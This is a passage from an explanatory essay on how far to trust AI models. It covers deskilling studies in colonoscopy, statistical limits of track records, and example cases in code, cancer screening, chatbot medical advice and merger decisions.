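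*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had a similar program, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The study measured the share of patients found to have at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Among experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the program and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the program and 36.3% afterwards, but the before and after rates were about the same once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

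The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the program on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, which would look more like inattention than forgetting. Their results don't rule out a real loss, since the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. They also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

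A doctor could not easily detect a loss like this in herself. Reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes about 810 examinations before it and 810 after, by the formula that gave 770 takeovers. The Polish doctors averaged 76 unaided examinations each over the whole study.

Rousse and Scapini worry most about people who never learn to do the work without AI, and none of these studies covers them. Even the less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they started. If hospitals stopped training people to find growths without AI, the effect might not show until the last doctors who could do so retired.

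How much this matters depends on what else can check the model. A biopsy will show whether the mole program was right even if no doctor can still diagnose a mole by eye. But nobody biopsies a growth that both the doctor and the program missed, and for a legal opinion or a research plan, another person's judgement may be the only check. In such fields, employers would have to pay people to keep making some judgements unaided. The Polish centres in effect did this by switching the program off on certain days. The practice would also produce new human judgements for training and testing later models.

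### Four questions to ask

Before relying on a model's answer, a person could ask how predictable the field is, whether this model's answers on similar cases have been scored, whether its mistakes will be noticed in time to correct them, and who can do so.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, including regularity in the field, also apply to track records. Where outcomes depend mostly on luck, a good record is weak evidence of skill. If 1,000 programs guess at random whether the stock market will rise each month, about one of them will be right ten months in a row, and buyers will probably hear about that one because its owner will advertise it.

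A model's track record should come from the version in use, because a new version can be worse at some of the work. It should also cover similar cases and be measured by someone other than the seller. Adoption by a hospital can be a misleading credential. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when outside researchers checked it. Shown one patient with sepsis and one without, it would give the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

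Even a perfect record has to be long. If a model has made no serious mistakes in n cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about:

3 / n

A model that makes no serious mistakes in n cases could still have a serious mistake rate of about 3/n. At that rate, a run of n cases without a serious mistake would have a 5% chance of happening. After 300 perfect cases, the rate could therefore still be 1%, which would mean 500 serious mistakes among 50,000 patients.

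Mistakes also have to become visible while someone can still act on them. In Goldman's example, an eclipse will eventually show which astronomer was right, but too late to help anyone choose between them today. The person responding to a mistake needs both the skill to recognise it and the power to reverse it, so the loss of human skill matters even when a model is very good.

### Tested code, a diagnosis and a merger

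Suppose a programmer asks a model for code that removes duplicate addresses from a customer list, and the code passes tests that she wrote beforehand. She hardly needs to trust the model, because software behaves predictably, the tests check the code she will use, a failure shows within seconds, and she can restore the old list. If the model also wrote the tests, passing them is much weaker evidence that the code is correct, because the same misunderstanding may have shaped both. If the code handles payments, it may have a serious security hole that no test covers and that nobody notices until a thief finds it. She should then have somebody else review the code, however good the model's record is.

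How far to trust a model's diagnosis depends greatly on the kind of case. Breast screening does well on all four questions. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual practice of having two radiologists read each scan. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the readers had missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is the sort of record Goldman had in mind, but the trial tested radiologists using AI, so it would not justify replacing the radiologists.

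When a person alone at night asks a chatbot about a sudden headache, the chatbot has not examined her, it may have no scored record with patients who describe their own symptoms, and there may be nobody to notice a mistake. It makes sense for her to trust some answers more than others. She can reasonably act on advice to go to hospital, because if it is wrong, she loses an evening and a doctor corrects the mistake. If the chatbot tells her to lie down in a dark room, she should check with a nurse or a doctor, because she may die before anyone can correct a mistake.

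There is little reason to trust a model as an expert when it recommends going ahead with a merger. The signs that help predict whether a merger will succeed are mostly weak, no model has a scored record of mergers it recommended, and the results take years to appear. The decision is also hard to reverse, because a board can't easily separate two companies once they have combined their staff and computer systems.

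The board can still use a model for parts of the decision. It can ask whether any of the target's contracts end if the owner changes, and a lawyer can check the clauses the model finds. It can also ask how likely the largest customer is to renew within a year, since people can score forecasts of this kind and models now have a respectable record at them. The board should not treat sound answers to these questions as proof that the model is right about the merger.

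A human adviser would do little better on the same test. An investment banker has seen more mergers than the directors have, but she rarely has a scored record of her past advice either, and she may earn most of her fee only if the deal goes through. The directors can at least sue her, but that doesn't make her advice more likely to be right.
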